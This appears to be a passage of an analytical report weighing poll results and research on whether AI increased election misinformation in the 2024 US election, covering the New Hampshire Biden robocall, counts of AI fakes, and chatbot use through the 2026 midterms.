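The AP-NORC poll and the academic survey by Yan and colleagues seem to differ on whether people who know more about AI worry more. In the AP-NORC poll, 66% of people more familiar with AI tools expected an increase in misinformation, compared with 51% of those less familiar. In the academic survey, people who had used tools such as ChatGPT were about as concerned as people who hadn't (odds ratio 1.04, where 1 means no difference). People who could name the latest version of ChatGPT were somewhat less concerned, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

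The two results fit together if "familiar" in the AP-NORC poll meant having heard or read about AI, as its percentages suggest. Yan and colleagues found that exposure to news about AI did go with concern. Each step up a seven-point scale, from never seeing such news to seeing it several times an hour, multiplied the odds of being concerned by 1.28. AP-NORC's gap corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.9, or roughly two and a half of those steps. The outcomes are different, so this is only a rough comparison, but the direction is the same. (Benz, however, wrote that AI *users* in the AP-NORC poll were more concerned. The public data file could show whether that holds separately from having heard about AI.)

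Yan and colleagues emphasize television. People who got AI news from it had 1.47 times the odds of being concerned. The difference was largest among those aged 65 and over, where 91% of people who got AI news from television were concerned, against 74% of those who did not. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, judging from the percentages, only 31 of the 108 people of that age in the sample did not get AI news from television. The estimate for print was almost as large as the one for television and just missed statistical significance. The answer option was also "TV and radio", so it did not measure television alone. General news exposure is a safer explanation than television, though worry may lead people to follow AI news more closely, rather than the reverse.

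### The argument over polls in 2026

By 2026 advocates were testing how the wording of their own questions affected the results. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters that June, found that support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. The institute takes this as evidence that support holds when the framing changes, and a majority did favor oversight on every question. But with a 19-point range, quoting only one of the figures could mislead readers.

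The 78% support for mandatory standards came from a choice between those standards and no regulation. The description of the standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, goals that are hard to oppose. Three agree/disagree statements drew even more support, at 82% to 86%. Those statements covered different proposals, such as a guaranteed off switch, so the question format can't explain the whole difference. But acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, would also produce higher support.

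Two questions on data centers show more clearly how support for a ban depends on the alternative offered, because both worded the ban the same way. Support for banning local data centers was 57% when the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when it was data centers with safeguards.

The institute says that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results. This is reassuring about the institute's opt-in samples, but YouGov used identical wording, so its results couldn't reveal a problem with the questions. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a university center, is a better check because it used its own question. In that survey, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, which is within the institute's range.

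Critics of regulation have started to attack such polls directly. In March 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors rapid adoption of technology and takes money from technology companies, published *Polling as Propaganda*. The paper attacks *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a report by the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research.

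Some of the criticism is fair. Blue Rose asked people to choose between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits, and helping those companies innovate, even if they profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". People chose helping workers by 58% to 20%, as they probably would with any question like that. The report's last slide also ranks political videos by how much they increase support for Democrats, and the example script claims that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years.

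Other parts of ITIF's critique are weaker. ITIF accuses Blue Rose of priming people by mentioning a "rigged" economy before measuring their views. But Blue Rose asked about a rigged system in December 2025 and about workers and profits in a separate survey in March 2026, so the first question could have primed answers to the second only if the March survey repeated it. ITIF also complains that Blue Rose led with the 69% who thought AI smarter than humans would be mostly harmful and buried a finding that Americans were almost evenly split on AI's future, with 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic, but both figures are on the same slide. ITIF also leaves out another Blue Rose question, about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole, on which 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic.

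## Whether AI increased misinformation in the 2024 election

AI probably increased misinformation in the 2024 election, but only slightly. A slight increase is enough to make the 58% who expected an increase right, because AP-NORC asked only whether AI would increase or decrease the spread of false information. It doesn't support the predictions of the 31% who expected a large increase, or of the experts who warned of a flood of deepfakes.

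About 60% of adults had expected either a small increase in misinformation or not much difference. The question didn't define the boundary between "a little" and "not much difference", and the evidence is too rough to show which group was closer to correct.

Measuring whether AI increased misinformation in 2024 would require comparing the amount that spread with the amount that would have spread without AI, which nobody can observe. AI also stops some false content. Schneier and Sanders (2024), in *The apocalypse that wasn’t*, point out that platforms use it to moderate posts and that OpenAI used its own models to disrupt an Iranian influence operation before the election, but they don't estimate how much misinformation this prevented. The available evidence is mostly about how much false content people made with AI.

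### Counts of AI fakes

The News Literacy Project, a nonprofit that teaches people how to judge news, collected 941 pieces of false content about the 2024 US election and found that only 6% involved AI, according to its *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard*. The most common tactic, with 147 cases, was to state a falsehood without offering any evidence.

The 6% is a rough upper limit on how much AI increased the number of false claims. It amounts to about 56 cases, which leaves 885 that didn't involve AI. If none of the 56 would have existed without AI, the increase was 56 / 885, or about 6%. If people would have made some of them anyway with Photoshop or a voice actor, the increase was smaller.

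This ceiling could be too low, because the collection is not a random sample. The News Literacy Project's *Misinformation Dashboard* (2024) describes it as every viral example that staff could find, partly by following fact-checkers. It would omit any fake that fooled everyone and anything that circulated only in private messages. Staff also couldn't easily tell whether someone had used a chatbot to write a false post. Still, these errors could hide a large effect only if they affected AI cases far more than others. For AI to have increased the number of false claims by half, there would have to be about 440 AI cases, so staff would have missed seven of every eight AI cases and none of the others.

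A bigger problem is that the collection counts each falsehood once, however many people saw it. The AP-NORC question was about spread, and a few very popular AI images could matter more than hundreds of obscure posts. There is some evidence against this possibility. A study co-written by Herbert Chang of Dartmouth College found that AI-generated images were less viral than traditional memes, according to *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024), a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

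In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases of AI use that the magazine WIRED had recorded in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Some of these were parody, and some were campaign material in which AI improved the presentation, such as a speech translated into a language the candidate didn't speak. A California candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters.

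For each of the other 39 cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. (One video in WIRED's database featured a hired actor and no AI.) They argue that distributing false content has always been harder than making it, and that the people most likely to accept it already agree with its message. Edited or mislabelled real footage, often called "cheap fakes", can work just as well on them. Kapoor and Narayanan note that cheap fakes were seven times as common as AI-generated content in the News Literacy Project's data.

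The cost estimates show that people could have made the same fakes without AI, but not that they would have. A campaign can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but that price would put off most people who make a fake image for fun and post it the same afternoon. The number of cases, 78, is also small enough that Kapoor and Narayanan say many may be missing, although a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, which started earlier, has only 133.

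Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported an even lower share than the News Literacy Project. *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024) put AI content about elections, politics and social topics at less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. The figure covers elections in other countries, including India and Mexico, as well as the US. It also seems to measure political AI content as a share of misinformation on every subject, so AI's share of political misinformation was presumably higher. Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs, and the company had an interest in reporting that its safeguards had worked. The figure excludes other platforms, and Clegg wrote that some people posted fictitious videos on X and Telegram instead, which US intelligence agencies linked to Russia.

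### The New Hampshire robocall

The best-known deepfake of the election was a robocall in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told voters to save their vote for November. Thousands of likely Democratic voters received it on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary.

The Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes how the call was made. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. An acquaintance, whom news reports identified as a New Orleans street magician, produced the voice with software from ElevenLabs and received $150. Kramer then had a calling company send the message and display the phone number of someone connected with the Biden write-in campaign. The company had started 9,581 calls by 7:12 that evening.

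The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID rather than the cloned voice, under a law that would also have applied if he had hired an impersonator. New Hampshire charged him with 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all 22 in June 2025 (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). The defence had argued that the primary was a straw poll that the Democratic National Committee hadn't sanctioned, that Biden wasn't a declared candidate in it, and that the message never gave his name. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, had already agreed to a $1 million settlement.

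That November, a federal judge in a civil case ordered Kramer to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and banned him from doing anything similar nationwide. Kramer had not appeared in court. He said he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC, according to the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*.

Nobody knows whether the call kept anyone at home. Biden won the primary on write-in votes, and Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that many people would believe the president was phoning them personally to ask them not to vote. They also correctly point out that a voice impersonator could have recorded the call. But Kramer testified that he made it to warn people about AI, and if he was telling the truth, there would have been no call without AI. He was facing decades in prison and had reason to give a favorable explanation, so his testimony deserves some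 doubt.

The robocall shows that one person with little money could reach thousands of voters with a cloned voice. But one case is very little evidence of how often this happened, and Tuquero notes that the robocall stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

### Real pictures that politicians called fake

AI also gave politicians a new way to deny things. In August 2024 Donald Trump said that AI had generated a crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters at a rally near Detroit. PolitiFact confirmed that the crowd was real. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI after CNN reported on offensive comments he had made on a pornography forum. An expert told a local television station that Robinson's explanation was nearly impossible.

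Researchers call the benefit of such denials the "liar's dividend". A false claim that something is AI-generated is misinformation, and AI made such claims more plausible. A count of AI-made content doesn't include them, because the picture is genuine, so the 6% ceiling leaves out one way in which AI could have increased misinformation. But politicians denied real evidence long before AI, so only some of these denials count as an increase.

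### What voters thought they had seen

Far more voters believed they had seen AI content than the counts would suggest. In a Tech Policy Press/YouGov poll of 1,118 voters in August 2024, 58% reported seeing political content on social media that they thought was AI-generated, up from 47% in June (Bernard, 2024, *Poll Indicates Broad Support for Regulating AI-Generated Media Related to Elections*). The match with AP-NORC's 58% is a coincidence. In October, 55% of 2,001 registered voters surveyed by Morning Consult said they had been exposed to AI-generated fake information about the election, according to *Fifty-five percent of voters say they’ve seen AI misinformation this election*, by MacKenzie for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI rules.

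These figures don't contradict the low counts, because more than half of voters could have seen the same handful of images. The Tech Policy Press question also covered AI content of any kind, whether or not it was deceptive. Bernard mentions an image of Harris presiding over a Soviet-style convention, which few people could have mistaken for a photograph.

Self-reports are also unreliable because people are bad at recognising AI content. Bernard cites studies in which people told real from fake about 50% to 60% of the time, barely better than guessing, yet 67% of the voters in this poll were at least somewhat confident that they could. The rise from June to August may mean that there was more AI content or that news coverage had made people more likely to suspect it, and neither poll can separate the two explanations.

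### Did safeguards prevent a larger increase?

By the end of 2024, the common view was that the fears had not come true. Tuquero wrote that the anticipated avalanche of AI misinformation "never materialized", and Schneier and Sanders called AI misinformation "not as catastrophic as feared". Both are reasonable responses to predictions of catastrophe, but most respondents in the AP-NORC poll hadn't predicted one.

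One reply is that the warnings prevented the harm. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, told PolitiFact that attention from advocates, governments, researchers and the public "did matter". Within weeks of the New Hampshire call, the FCC confirmed that existing limits on robocalls covered AI voices, and many states passed deepfake laws. Meta required political advertisers to disclose their use of AI, and its image generator blocked 590,000 requests for pictures of the main candidates and Biden in the month before the election. The federal Foreign Malign Influence Center listed restrictions on AI tools among the obstacles foreign governments would have to overcome.

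It is less clear how much these measures achieved. A refused request doesn't necessarily mean a deepfake was prevented, because the same person may have asked several times or used a different tool. PolitiFact found that Meta's own generator readily made images that could support the false story about Haitian immigrants eating pets in Springfield, Ohio. Schneier and Sanders say that OpenAI's ban on political uses was ineffective and that such use was widespread. If they are right, safeguards explain little of the shortfall, and a better explanation is that people who wanted to mislead voters didn't need AI. The Springfield story began with false claims by politicians before the AI images appeared, and a Russian network used an actor to accuse Harris of a hit-and-run.

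Even if the safeguards worked, the people who expected a large increase in misinformation were wrong, though their worry may have been reasonable. The AP-NORC Center had asked them how AI would affect the election, not how it would affect an election without safeguards.

Another reply is that nobody measured the effects. Schneier and Sanders concede that it is unclear whether the fakes had any real effect, so an effect can't be ruled out. This is a good objection to the claim that AI changed no votes, but it matters less here because the poll asked about the spread of false information, not votes.

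The 58% of adults who predicted that AI would increase misinformation were very likely right. People used AI to make and share some false content that they wouldn't otherwise have made, and there is no sign that AI removed a comparable amount. The case for a large increase is weak, because it would require most AI fakes to have escaped notice or the known ones to have had a far bigger audience than other falsehoods.

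### Use of chatbots for election information

Few people in the 2023 poll expected to get election information from a chatbot. The figures were still low in the later surveys, from 2026, even though far more people used chatbots by then.

*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, October 2026) reports the results of a Pew survey of 5,273 adults. Two polls of voters that year asked similar questions. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a poll that Change Research ran in May, and *Voters are using AI to fact check* describes one by the Rainey Center, a think tank.

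| Survey | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October 2023 | At least somewhat likely to get election information from a chatbot | 14% |
| Change Research, May 2026 | Plan to seek political information from chatbots | 15% |
| Rainey Center, 2026 | Have ever used AI to learn about politics or decide something as a voter | 9% |
| Pew, October 2026 | Are using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |

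The two higher figures measure plans and the two lower ones measure what people had done, so if anything, the 14% was probably too high. The Rainey Center's question is the most useful for 2024 because "ever" includes that year. The result suggests that fewer than one voter in ten used AI this way during the presidential election. Google and OpenAI discouraged this use near the end of the campaign by restricting their chatbots from answering election questions.

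By 2026 about half of adults used chatbots, roughly twice the share who had ever tried one in October 2023, so inexperience no longer explains why few people use them for elections. But these surveys don't count people who read an AI summary above their search results without asking a chatbot anything. Change Research found that a much larger share of voters was likely to get AI election information this way.

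*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes work by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who found that users asked chatbots factual questions about politics, such as when an election was, much more often than they asked whom to vote for. This fits the 2023 poll, in which people objected far less to chatbots explaining how to register than to chatbots helping to choose a candidate. Kevin Greene of Princeton tested chatbots' answers to practical questions about voting and found most of them accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish. An error rate of 5% to 8% is still high for questions like these.

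### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI more openly in the 2026 midterm elections. In one ad, an AI-generated version of James Talarico, a Texas Democrat, read old tweets aloud. The video was a deepfake, but if the tweets were real, it is debatable how much false information it contained.

*Scripps News poll* (Rafferty, 2026), a story on a survey by Scripps News and Talker Research, reported that 43% of voters said in October that AI ads had fooled them during the campaign. (An earlier version of the story that day had 40% in the headline.) This figure is hard to interpret. People can report being fooled only if they found out, so it leaves out everyone who never did. It may also include people who wrongly decided that a genuine ad was AI-generated. It can't be compared with the 2024 polls, which asked whether people had seen AI content, not whether it had fooled them.

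The tools had improved since 2024. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reported that deepfake videos swayed opinion as effectively as real media in a Utah Valley University experiment. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, was nonetheless more worried about the liar's dividend, in which bad actors dismiss real material as fake. He told Axios in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that this was a bigger danger than AI content duping people.

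In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) survey that summer, 35% of adults said AI would make it harder to correct false information, while 46% said it would make complicated information easier to understand. Only 20% thought it was easy to check whether AI-generated information was accurate.

On 19 November 2026, Bode and Groome published an account of what researchers had learned, but it covers a meeting held a few days before the midterms, so it does not assess those elections. Speakers were less concerned about a wave of deepfakes than about election officials, who worried about inaccurate AI content and the loss of public trust and often lacked the staff and skills to respond. Lia Merivaki of Washington State University advised state and local governments to make their own rules. Mark Krass of the Brennan Center for Justice tested how well six chatbots rejected election conspiracy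 theories, with promising results.
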